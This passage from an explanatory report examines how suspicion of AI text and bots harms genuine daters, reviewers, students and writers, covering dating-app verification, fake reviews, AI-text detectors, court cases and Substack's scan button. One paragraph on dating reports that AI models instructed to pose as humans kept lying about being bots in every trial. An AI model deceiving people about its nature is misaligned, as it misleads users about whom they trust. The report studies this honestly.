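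After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight, since people who know the answer can reinterpret small oddities as obvious signs. But the question had also become much easier, because participants now knew that exactly one partner was a machine and could compare the two after a week's experience of both. This suggests they had noticed useful differences all along but had no reason to connect them with AI.

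A warning at the start might therefore have helped participants identify the AI. It might also have made them suspect the person, but the final question couldn't measure how often this happened, because everyone who picked the AI automatically judged the other partner to be human. By contrast, a dater with two matches doesn't know whether one, both or neither is a bot.

The signs that made participants doubt the AI, such as kindness, close attention and wide knowledge, are also a poor guide for judging real people, because many daters hope to find these qualities. The researchers had programmed the AI to make typing errors and reply slowly, which a dater might find reassuring. Someone who screened matches on these signs could accept the AI and reject a considerate person who writes carefully. Gressel and colleagues do not report whether anyone suspected the human partner, so this is an inference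 from the signs that participants used.

### How daters can test a match

Asking a match whether they are a bot is the simplest test, but it is nearly worthless against an AI told to lie. Gressel and colleagues tested three AI models that had been instructed to pose as a person. They asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and the models kept up the pretence in all 300 trials. The more recent models in *RealityTest* sometimes admitted to being AI despite such instructions, but too rarely for a dater to rely on. The question also doesn't help a dater spot a human scammer, who can truthfully give the same answer as a genuine match.

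Video calls are harder to fake, but the insiders described brief "verification" calls with face-swapping software as routine, and some operations used a stand-in. Gressel and colleagues suggest that daters could instead set tasks that people do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tasks go out of date as models improve, and they don't detect human scammers. A genuine match may also find it insulting to be asked to solve a puzzle.

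Software that reads the messages has not solved the problem either. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations of the kind scammers use to build trust, and ran them through three commercial filters for harmful content. The filters flagged some messages but never for the right reason. One classed a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. At this stage of a scam, the messages are as warm and ordinary as those between two people who like each other. Photographs are no easier to check. The trade site DatingNews reports that Match Group's head of safety said the company's attempts to detect AI-generated images had underwhelming results.

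Daters may do better to watch what a match asks for. ConsumerAffairs' *Tinder's verification tool isn't foolproof* advises them to look out for rushed intimacy, requests to move to another app and requests for money. Watching for requests for money protects against both bots and human scammers, and it rarely casts suspicion on genuine daters, since few of them ask a stranger for money. A request to move to another app is a weaker sign, because many real couples switch apps too.

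### Compulsory face checks

Tinder now requires new users in many places to prove that they are the person in their photos. According to Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025), a new member records a short video selfie, and software checks that a live person is on camera and compares their face with the profile pictures. If they match, the profile gets a badge. The company deletes the video but keeps an encrypted map of the face, which it uses to check new photos and detect people with several accounts. By October 2025 the check was compulsory for new users in seven countries and California, and Match Group planned to extend it to other states.

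Match Group says that when Tinder used Face Check together with other new safety measures, users' exposure to potential bad actors fell by more than 60% and reports of bad actors fell by more than 40%. These figures don't show what Face Check achieved alone. Match Group later told congressional investigators that trials in the United States had cut users' interactions with scam accounts by 70%, according to Greig. Face Check plausibly contributed to these large improvements, since someone who wants to run hundreds of profiles now needs a face for each.

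The 60% figure also depends on Match Group's ability to recognise bad actors, which include spammers and scammers as well as bots. If some scammers pass the check and then go undetected, exposure will seem to have fallen further than it has. The congressional investigators found that Tinder had gone years without updating the models it used to detect scammers, a finding that a company official called "false and misleading".

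Even if the reduction is real, it may not be enough to make trust safe when the stakes are high. If 5 of every 100 profiles a dater saw belonged to bad actors, removing 60% of those 5 would leave 2 in 97, or about 2%. That is low enough for a conversation or a coffee in a public place, but it is about twice the 1% limit for trusting someone when the harm from misplaced trust would be 99 times the possible benefit.

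The badge also proves less than a dater might assume. Match Group awards it when the face matches "a profile photo", so the other pictures may not be accurate. According to ConsumerAffairs, a recent investigation found that scammers could get verified with stolen or manipulated photos, and experts there point out that the check applies only to the moment it is done. It can't show who writes the messages a week later. A verified member could have ChatGPT write them or let software run the whole account.

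Genuine photographs also don't reveal a person's intentions. Michigan Public's *Online dating giant Match Group is slow to remove dangerous daters* (2025) describes a Denver cardiologist who used real photographs of himself on Tinder and Hinge, and who drugged and sexually assaulted women he met there. Match Group received a report about him as early as 2020, but he kept using the apps for years, and Hinge even promoted him as a "standout" match.

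A badge could restore some of the trust that genuine daters lose to suspicion. In the Harris survey, 81% of singles said they would be more likely to use an app that confirmed every profile belonged to a person. Match Group reports "meaningful improvements" in how authentic and trustworthy users find Tinder, but gives no number. Members who joined before the check became compulsory could lose out, because a missing badge may now look suspicious.

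Some genuine users may fail the check by mistake. Accounts that fail may face a review or lose some features, according to GASA's *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams*. Match Group's announcement gives no figure for genuine users who fail, so the extent of the harm from these errors is unknown.

These errors may soon become more public. Shiel reports that a law President Donald Trump signed in October 2026 requires dating services to notify anyone who has communicated with an account they banned for fraud. The notice could save victims who are still talking to a scammer on another app and don't know about the ban. But if a service banned a genuine dater for fraud by mistake, it would also have to notify everyone that person had talked to.

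## Product and business reviews

Shoppers usually read several strangers' reviews at once and, unlike daters deciding whether one match is real, have no particular interest in any of the writers. If some of the reviews may be fake, discounting all of them is easier than finding out which ones are.

### How doubt about some reviews affects all of them

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how this kind of doubt can damage a market, using the example of used cars. Buyers can't tell a good car from a "lemon", though sellers can, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less, and more owners of good cars give up selling, even if they describe their cars honestly.

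Honest praise can lose value in a similar way. Suppose half of all products are good and half are poor. Real customers give five stars to a good product 80% of the time and to a poor one 40% of the time. Fake reviews always give five stars, and buyers believe that the same share *f* of every product's reviews is fake. The chance that a review has five stars is then *f* + 0.8(1 − *f*) for a good product and *f* + 0.4(1 − *f*) for a poor one. The table shows what a careful buyer should conclude.

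| Believed share of fakes | Chance the product is good after one five-star review | Five-star reviews in a row needed to be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 4 |
| 5% | 65% | 4 |
| 20% | 62% | 5 |
| 40% | 58% | 7 |

In this example, a buyer initially thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good. A five-star review raises that estimate by 15 percentage points if the buyer believes that 5% of reviews are fake, but by only 8 if the buyer believes that 40% are, even when the review is genuine. Suspicion doesn't reduce the weight of critical reviews, because they are all assumed to be genuine.

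The example adapts a model from *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024), which studied reviews that Amazon sellers had bought from people, not AI text. The researchers found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting paid reviewers in private Facebook groups. They then asked 401 people how many of 100 random Amazon products had bought reviews. The average answer was 31%, compared with 19% in the researchers' data. Participants also estimated the chance that particular products had bought reviews, and could earn money for judging correctly. Their estimates averaged 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them. Another 100 participants who could also read the reviews did no better. People were most suspicious of products with high ratings, especially those with few reviews.

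Suspicion of fake reviews also hurts honest sellers, because buyers can't tell which sellers to doubt. Gandhi and colleagues included buyers' beliefs about fake reviews in a model of demand on Amazon, then simulated a market with no fake reviews in which buyers stayed just as suspicious. Honest sellers sold about 1.5% fewer units and made about 1.7% less profit than in a market where buyers trusted reviews. This resembles spillover distrust, although the buyers suspected paid reviewers rather than machines.

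In the same simulations, fake reviews cost honest sellers more when buyers fully believed them, about 3.2% of their profit. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which summarises a later version of the study, says instead that mistrust hurts honest sellers more. Buyers lose little from mistrust. In that later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that lower prices largely make up for buyers' mistakes, because sellers who can't stand out by their ratings have to compete on price.

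These losses are far smaller than the collapse Akerlof described. But the simulation doesn't show what happens if honest sellers leave the market, and in his argument their departure causes the collapse.

### Whether readers can recognise AI reviews

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues showed 288 British adults 50 short reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon customers. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half, following instructions to vary the length, sound casual and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. Participants correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the AI reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, so their suspicion was almost unrelated to whether a review was real.

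Participants relied heavily on the star rating. They tended to call enthusiastic reviews fake, which made them better at catching the AI ones and worse at recognising the real ones. Some of this doubt may have been reasonable, since a few of the Amazon reviews could have been paid for, but participants were asked whether a human or an AI had written each review.

Seven AI models judged the same reviews and were right between 36% and 50% of the time. Most labeled nearly every review real, so they rarely flagged a human-written review as fake but caught only about 9% of the fakes. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

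### What readers do when they believe a review is AI-written

*Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) reports three experiments with Yelp reviews of local businesses. In the first, 292 people each read two reviews, either originals or ChatGPT rewrites. The researchers told some readers that the customer had written the review and others that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. In the second, 587 people read only originals. The researchers told some that ChatGPT had written or edited the review, and some that it described a "verified in-person experience". The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed from those for an original review that readers believed a customer had written.

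| Experiment | Review and description | Authenticity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human review, described as AI | −2.53 | −1.28 |
| 1 | AI review, described as AI | −1.77 | −0.55 |
| 1 | AI review, described as human | −0.13 | +0.27 |
| 2 | Human review, described as AI | −1.35 | −0.84 |
| 2 | Human review, described as AI-edited | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| 2 | Described as AI, verified experience | −0.30 | +0.07 |
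| 2 | Described as AI-edited, verified experience | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| 2 | Described as human, verified experience | +0.16 | +0.21 |

AI text did no harm when readers believed that a customer had written it. In the first experiment, the AI label did the most harm to genuine reviews that the researchers had mislabeled, more than to reviews that AI had actually written. The penalty for AI editing could also hurt honest reviewers, such as people who ask a chatbot to tidy up a review they wrote in a second language.

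In the third experiment, 286 participants each rated six Yelp reviews without being told who had written them, and only afterwards estimated how much of each was AI-written. Among the reviews that the detector ZeroGPT had flagged as AI, those that readers also suspected scored 0.89 points lower for authenticity than unflagged reviews, while those that readers did not suspect scored no lower. However, some readers may have suspected a review because they already disliked it.

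Real readers reacted in a similar way. Knight and colleagues ran the AI detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 reviews of San Francisco restaurants. Among reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones received about a sixth of a standard deviation fewer "useful" votes. The detector also flagged some reviews written before ChatGPT existed, presumably nearly all by humans, but these did not receive fewer votes. Readers may have started to distrust a style they had once accepted, or the newer reviews may really have been worse.

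None of these experiments measured spillover distrust, because no group of readers was told only that some reviews might be AI-written. Wang and Zhang (2024) registered a trial that comes close, *Deciphering the Impact of AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Consumer Behavior*. They planned to vary the proportion of AI-written fakes and measure how much 600 to 1,200 adults would pay for products, but the register lists no results.

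In an experiment in *Authentic or Fabricated*, 302 people read five-star restaurant reviews. Unlabelled AI reviews made them more eager to visit, as human-written ones did. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. Fake reviews led more of them to pick worse products, at an estimated cost of 12 cents for every dollar spent. Teaching people about fake reviews reduced this harm by 44%. Suspicion can therefore help buyers, but the 44% doesn't account for what honest sellers may lose when buyers become warier.

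### Genuine reviews removed by mistake

Review sites also remove reviews they suspect are fake. Trustpilot, a large site for reviews of businesses, removes about 6% of its reviews as fake, and its software finds about 82% of the reviews it removes, according to company figures cited in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026). Neither figure measures how often Trustpilot is wrong.

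Suppose a site reports that it removed 6,000 reviews as fake. The total would be the same whether 100 of those reviews were genuine or 2,000 were. Successful appeals would reveal some mistakes, but many reviewers won't notice that their review is gone or won't bother to appeal. To estimate the error rate, the site would have to check a random sample of removed reviews, for example against purchase records.

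Small businesses probably suffer most from these mistakes. Losing three reviews hurts a restaurant with 15 far more than one with 1,500. Shoppers in Gandhi and colleagues' survey were especially suspicious of high ratings based on few reviews, which is what a good new business has. In the worked example, such a business needs seven five-star reviews to earn the confidence that four would have earned in a more trusting market. If a filter removes some of those reviews, the business takes even longer to earn that confidence.

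Reviewers who want to be believed have a reason to write less enthusiastically, add a small complaint or leave in a spelling mistake. If many do this, ratings will become a less accurate measure of customer satisfaction. These tactics wouldn't distinguish human reviewers from machines for long, since Meng and colleagues had already told their model to make mistakes.

Reviewers can also falsely accuse authors of using AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and under 6% in every other category. Two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. Others had better grounds. For example, several readers independently reported that an author did not seem to exist. Books that drew accusations ranked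 no lower on the bestseller lists than the rest, but the sample would have missed any book that lost enough sales to drop off the lists.

### The FTC's rule on fake reviews

The FTC adopted a rule on reviews in August 2024, as Gennaro (2025) reports in *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*, and the rule took effect that October. It bans fake reviews and reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. It also bans reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection, payment that depends on a review being positive or negative, and the suppression of negative reviews. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

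Under the rule, a review is fake if the reviewer did not have the experience it describes, whether or not a chatbot wrote the text. A diner who has a chatbot polish an honest account of a meal has not misrepresented anything.

KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the FTC sent its first warning letters under the Consumer Review Rule on 22 December 2025, to ten unnamed companies. The letters were not findings of liability. The FTC and the Department of Justice have since sued Premium Home Service and asked for civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. A few cases can't show whether the rule has reduced the number of fake reviews. The rule also seems to offer little to an honest customer whose praise a filter removes by mistake, since its ban on suppression concerns negative reviews.

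### Verified purchases and reviewer histories

Shoppers may not need to know whether a human wrote a review if they can confirm that it describes a real customer's experience. A review is useful because someone tried the product, and an honest customer's account remains useful even if a chatbot wrote it up. Knight and colleagues' second experiment supports this argument, because the penalty for AI mostly disappeared when readers were told that the experience was verified.

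The experiment probably overstates how well such a mark works, because the researchers excluded people in the verified groups who did not believe the reviewer had really been there, but kept similar doubters in the other groups. Verified reviews described as AI still scored about 0.46 points lower for authenticity than verified reviews described as human.

A "verified purchase" mark can also be accurate but misleading, because it shows that someone placed an order, not that their opinion is independent. The paid reviewers that Gandhi and colleagues studied bought the products on Amazon, so their reviews carried the mark. The seller then refunded them through PayPal, sometimes with an extra $5 to $10. On average, an estimated 47% of the reviews of these products were fake.

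Verification makes fakes more expensive. A chatbot can write thousands of unverified reviews for almost nothing, but for each verified fake the seller has to give up a product, pay Amazon's fees and recruit someone. Lerman and colleagues found signs of this difference in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ones. New models accounted for most of the effect.

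Lerman and colleagues think businesses were using AI to attack competitors. Real customers who found it easier to write complaints could also explain part of the change, and Trustpilot may have caught more of the fake praise before the researchers could count it. If Lerman and colleagues are right, buyers who doubt only five-star reviews are overlooking many fake reviews written with AI.

A reviewer's history offers another check. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a limited pool of people, so their products share an unusual number of reviewers. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a test in which this kind of method was 93% accurate, though accuracy alone doesn't show how many honest sellers it would wrongly flag. Yelp gives its "Elite" badge to reviewers its staff vet each year. When Knight and colleagues followed the same reviewers over time, they found that more AI-like writing reduced "useful"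 votes for those without a badge but made no difference for Elite members. They could not tell whether the badge protected Elite members or whether those members used AI better.

Badges and review histories favour people who review often from one account. A customer who paid cash at a small café and wants to post a single review has no verified purchase or review history, and may look like a fake. Certifying that an account belongs to a human would help that customer a little and make it harder to run hundreds of accounts, but the paid reviewers in the Facebook groups would have passed because they were human.

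## Students and writers accused of using AI

Students and professional writers whose own work is mistaken for AI writing can lose a university place, a job or their reputation, whereas a customer whose honest review looks fake usually loses only the review.

### Freelancers and applicants under suspicion

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, by Kowe Kadoma, Danaé Metaxa and Mor Naaman, reports three hiring experiments with 334, 334 and 272 people in the United States. Each participant saw four invented freelancers, each with a name, a photograph and a sample press release. Humans had written every press release, but the researchers edited half of them to sound like AI by making three sentences wordier and swapping common words for rare ones, so that "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". The researchers told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, then asked them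 to rate how likely this was, how good the writing was and how willing they would be to hire the writer.

| Experiment | Freelancers | Share of judgements that AI wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men / women | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| Race | White men / Black men | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| Nationality | East Asian names / White American names | 42.0% / 35.1% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant, but it came from the edited press releases. Participants suspected both sexes about equally when the style was ordinary. The racial difference could easily be chance, and the difference for East Asian names was no longer significant once the analysis included writing style. The same two White men's names appeared in all three experiments, and suspicion of them ranged from 35.1% to 42.2%, a spread as wide as the largest gap between groups. The experiments are therefore weak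 evidence that any particular group faces more suspicion.

Participants were much less willing to hire the writer when they suspected AI. Their willingness was about 75 out of 100 when they felt sure a human had written the text and about 40 when they felt sure AI had. The drop was similar for every group. But the researchers didn't assign suspicion at random, so participants may have suspected AI because they thought the press release was poor. The researchers did assign the wordy style at random, but this doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because a phrase like "affable villagers" may be worse writing as well as more machine-like. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical.

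Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, come closer to separating suspicion of AI use from essay quality. Five admissions officers at an American master's programme in public policy rated up to 100 real application essays each, half of which the detector GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Using two six-point scales, the officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was that AI had written it.

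Quality scores were 0.13 points lower for each step towards "very likely AI". After the researchers adjusted for a language model's quality score, the applicant's academic record and whether GPTZero classified the essay as AI-written, the difference was still 0.11 points per step, or about half a point across the whole scale. In the same analysis, actual AI authorship made no detectable difference. A suspected applicant who didn't use AI may therefore lose about as many points as one who did. However, the language model's score may not have reflected weaknesses that the officers noticed, and five officers are a small sample.

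The officers' suspicions were more accurate than chance. GPTZero classified 67.8% of the essays they thought more likely AI than human as AI-written, and 70.4% of those they thought more likely human as human-written. These percentages suggest that the officers suspected roughly a third of the human essays.

Real admissions decisions show a penalty too. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants, and 2.6 points lower when essay quality was also held constant. The programme banned AI but did not use detectors, so the officers' own suspicions are a likely cause. Officers presumably also rejected some honest applicants because they suspected them of using AI. The admissions data can't show how many, because they identify probable AI users, not the applicants whom officers suspected.

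### How AI-text detectors work

Many detectors start from the idea that AI text is predictable. A language model reads the text and, at each point, estimates the probability of the word that actually comes next. If a text has *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If the model gave every word a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity would be 20. A low perplexity means that the model gave few of the words a low chance, which tends to be true of AI text. Some detectors also use burstiness, which Chambers and Kelley (2026) describe in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* as variation in sentence length and structure. AI text tends to vary less in these ways than human writing.

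Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, describe two more sophisticated approaches. Zero-shot detectors compare probabilities in subtler ways, for example between two language models, and need no training on labelled examples. Classifiers are trained on large labelled collections of human and AI text and learn whatever patterns separate the two. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, is a classifier.

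All these methods can wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated because of its style. People writing in a second language often use common words, simple sentences and repetition, which makes their prose predictable. A classifier can also learn to associate these features with AI text from its training data.

A detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set this threshold by deciding what rate of false positives it will tolerate, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. In their tests, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

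Teachers may also misread a detector's score. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated". The figure might be the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. None of these would show that a particular student wrote the essay under particular conditions. As Chambers and Kelley note, a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source. The student can then look at the source and reply, whereas a detector offers no comparable evidence.

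### How often detectors accuse honest writers

Detectors got their reputation for bias from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors called 61.3% of the essays AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%.

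The best commercial detectors now do far better. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them on 495 passages of blogging, fiction and scientific writing. The Decoder reports that all the passages dated from before ChatGPT's release, so a detector that flagged one as AI-written was almost certainly wrong. Isley and colleagues used the same method on application essays from 2020 to 2022, and Park and colleagues used it on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022.

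| Test | Detector and verdict | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero, "AI" | 0% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai, "AI" | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram, "AI" | 0–0.1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% |
| Park and colleagues | 13 public research detectors | 0–100% |
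| Jabarian and Imas | Open-source detectors | Up to 78% |

Finding no errors in 495 passages is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had submitted an English test score, more often than others. This is the best evidence here that the bias detectors showed in 2023 is not permanent. But it comes from one programme, whose applicants probably write better English than many students.

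Some of the research detectors that Park and colleagues tested flagged nearly every manuscript at their standard settings, while others flagged almost none. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Universities mostly buy commercial products, so these figures don't describe what most students face. But a worried student or an impatient teacher can easily paste an essay into a free tool without knowing how well it works.

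Pangram and GPTZero can call a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed verdicts as AI use, Pangram wrongly flagged 6% to 12% of applicants, depending on the year, for at least one essay. A university that acts on mixed verdicts will therefore accuse many more honest people than one that acts only on a clear "AI" verdict.

Autistic people have reported that detectors and readers mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley tested a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9% of posts from autism communities and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The gap remained when they cut longer posts to 300 words. But OpenAI built this detector in 2019 to recognise a model that is now obsolete, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic from where people posted. The result justifies testing current detectors for the same bias,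 but doesn't show that they have it.

Even a low error rate adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest work and its errors are independent, a student whose honest work is checked 40 times has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). That chance falls to about 4% with an error rate of 0.1%, and to about 0.4% with a rate of 0.01%, Pangram's own estimate according to the blog Late to the Future.

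The admissions data partly support this way of counting. In 2022, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.3% of essays and 1.4% of applicants, close to what five independent checks per applicant would give. Over a whole degree, errors are more likely to cluster, because a student whose style resembles AI text will probably keep writing that way. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but those who were would be flagged repeatedly, and a university might take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

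Where cheating is common, most flags are still correct. GPTZero flagged 56% of the programme's applicants in 2025 for at least one essay. If it wrongly flags about 0.8% of honest applicants, as it did before ChatGPT, at most one in 70 of those flagged was innocent. As with bots, the proportion of flagged people who are innocent would be much higher in a class where hardly anyone used AI.

### Accusations that went to court

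Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme for students with disabilities had helped him with it. His professor gave the essay zero and reported him for using AI. The detector Turnitin had scored it 100% AI-generated, and the professor wrote that it did not sound like Newby or any college student, according to Newsday. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors, both of which classified the essay as human-written.

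Adelphi's academic integrity officer found against Newby and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was light, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and suggested that Newby tell the office the essay was not written with AI. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected his appeal.

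In January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to remove it from his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). She held that the professor's email undermined his own accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the other detectors' results and let one official decide both the case and the appeal.

The ruling concerns Adelphi's evidence and procedure, and does not determine who wrote the essay. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge found the allegations "completely false", but those were Newby's words and don't appear in the judge's opinion. The article also notes that American courts rarely overturn universities' decisions on academic integrity. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, which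 few families could afford. The judge did not order the tuition refund Newby had also requested.

Dutch students can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest court for disputes in higher education. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* describes three of its rulings from the summer of 2026. In one, a marketing student in Groningen had submitted a reference list with invented details. He said he had asked ChatGPT only to reorganise the list, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The university pointed to three references in the main text that it believed AI had invented. The judge searched for them online, found a matching source for each, and cleared him of fraud.

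The other two students lost. One, in Rotterdam, had used AI to compile whole bibliographies without the disclosure statement her programme required. The second, in Maastricht, denied using AI. She blamed the errors in her references on haste, a poor internet connection and dyslexia, and submitted her notes to show how the errors had arisen, but they weren't in the notes. The court requires proof of AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt". It acknowledged that it had no conclusive evidence against her but considered fraud the best explanation, which sounds like a lower standard.

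These cases depended on evidence that someone could inspect, such as drafts, notes and sources, whereas the Adelphi case began with a score that nobody could check in the same way.

Other students have sued, but so far their claims are only allegations. *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability* (El-Yaouti, 2026) describes a student who says staff mistook traits linked to her disabilities for signs of AI in at least five essays. *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) covers a business student who sued Yale after it suspended him over a final exam.

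Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often such disputes happen. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the accused may have used AI, and detectors were much worse in 2023 than they are now.

### Trust between teachers and students

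Evidence about how suspicion affects classrooms is mostly anecdotal. In 2024 Bloomberg warned that a contest between detectors and tools for disguising AI text could damage trust between educators and students, but this was a prediction. Newby told Newsday that when he learned of the accusation, "I thought at first I was going to get arrested". In his appeal he wrote that his professor had tried to be kind but had made a big mistake. He might well trust his teachers less after that, but his case can't show whether detectors make students more guarded if they have never been accused.

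A university could test how AI detectors affect trust by scanning the work in some randomly chosen classes and not in others. It would tell students whether their class was being scanned, and later ask those who had never been accused how much they trusted their teacher. It could also have teachers from both groups of classes mark the same human-written essays. Teachers with a detector might become more suspicious because it keeps reminding them of AI, or less suspicious because it clears most of the work.

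Researchers have also rarely measured how honest students protect themselves. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* predicts that some students will emphasise how long an assignment took or change their style, and that teachers will ask for a history of the work. Some writers say online that they now hesitate to use the em dash because readers associate it with chatbots. Such remarks show that defensive writing exists, but not how common it is.

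Changing style may not work, since detection software and human readers respond to different features. Richer vocabulary made the 2023 essays look more human to detectors, but rare words made the freelancers' press releases look more like AI to readers. A student who simplifies their prose to reassure a teacher may make it more predictable and raise its AI score on some detectors. Detectors also disagree with each other. Park and colleagues found that professional editing of the manuscripts by humans raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

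Keeping drafts is a better defence, as the Groningen case shows, and it doesn't require anyone to write worse. But students have to start before anyone accuses them, and a person who writes in one sitting or deletes old files has little to show. A draft history is also imperfect proof, because a cheat can retype a chatbot's essay slowly and add some corrections.

### Substack's scan button

Readers can now run these checks on writers too. On 21 July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack added a button that scans a text with Pangram. According to the company's own statement, *Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026), the button works on posts, notes, replies and comments of more than 100 words published from that day on. It estimates how much of the text someone wrote by hand or with AI help, and shows the result only to the person who asked.

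Chris Best, a co-founder of Substack, says the company doesn't object to AI as such. He objects when readers unknowingly give their attention to "something with no human thought on the other end", which he calls Claudefishing, after Anthropic's chatbot. Writers can scan their drafts before publishing, add a statement headed "How I make this", and report and remove scans of their work that they think are mistaken. Best acknowledges that the AI detector Pangram is imperfect and can't tell how much care went into a text.

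It is easy to confuse a person who writes with AI with a bot. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Columbia Journalism Review that "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human". But his company's software examines text, and someone who writes with AI is still a person. Agents of Influence's *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* compares the scan to a "Made with AI" label that Meta put on a photograph. The photograph had been edited with some help from AI, but most people thought the label meant that AI had generated it. A reader who learns that AI helped with a post may similarly conclude that its author contributed nothing.

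The scan's format may also make errors more likely, because it estimates how much of a text involved AI, and a partly wrong result can harm a human writer as well as a completely wrong one. Pangram labeled at least 1.4% of the human-written admissions essays "AI" or "mixed". If that rate applied to Substack and the errors were independent, a writer with 40 scanned posts would have about a 43% chance of at least one being wrongly labeled as involving AI. Late to the Future notes that Pangram advises against scanning short or formulaic text, and a 100-word comment nearly fits that description.

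Some writers object to Substack's Pangram button on principle. Centers (2026), in *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?*, accepts that Pangram may be the best product of its kind but argues that the button treats every writer as a potential fraud and encourages every reader to investigate. The blog Tech Trenches points out that readers risk nothing by requesting a result that attaches to the writer. Readers were already investigating before Substack made it easy. De Vos (2026), in *The rise of AI suspicion*, describes research on two Reddit communities, with more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments, where people try to work out whether text, images and videos came from AI.

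Writers can also switch the scan off, but that may look suspicious. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Scott Dworkin (2026) urged his readers to scan everyone they read, and said there is "usually only one reason" to make a scan unavailable, which is to hide the score. One commenter on Cravotta's Substack newsletter said they planned to disable the scan on all their own essays.

Dworkin's inference becomes less reasonable as more honest writers switch off the scan. Suppose 200 of 1,000 writers rely on AI, and half of them switch it off. If 5% of the other 800 also switch it off, 100 of the 140 writers without a scan, or 71%, rely on AI. If 25% of the others switch it off on principle, the figure falls to 33%. But if readers treat a missing scan as an admission of AI use, honest writers will have a reason to leave it on, and the few who still refuse will look guiltier.

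### Better detectors or different assignments

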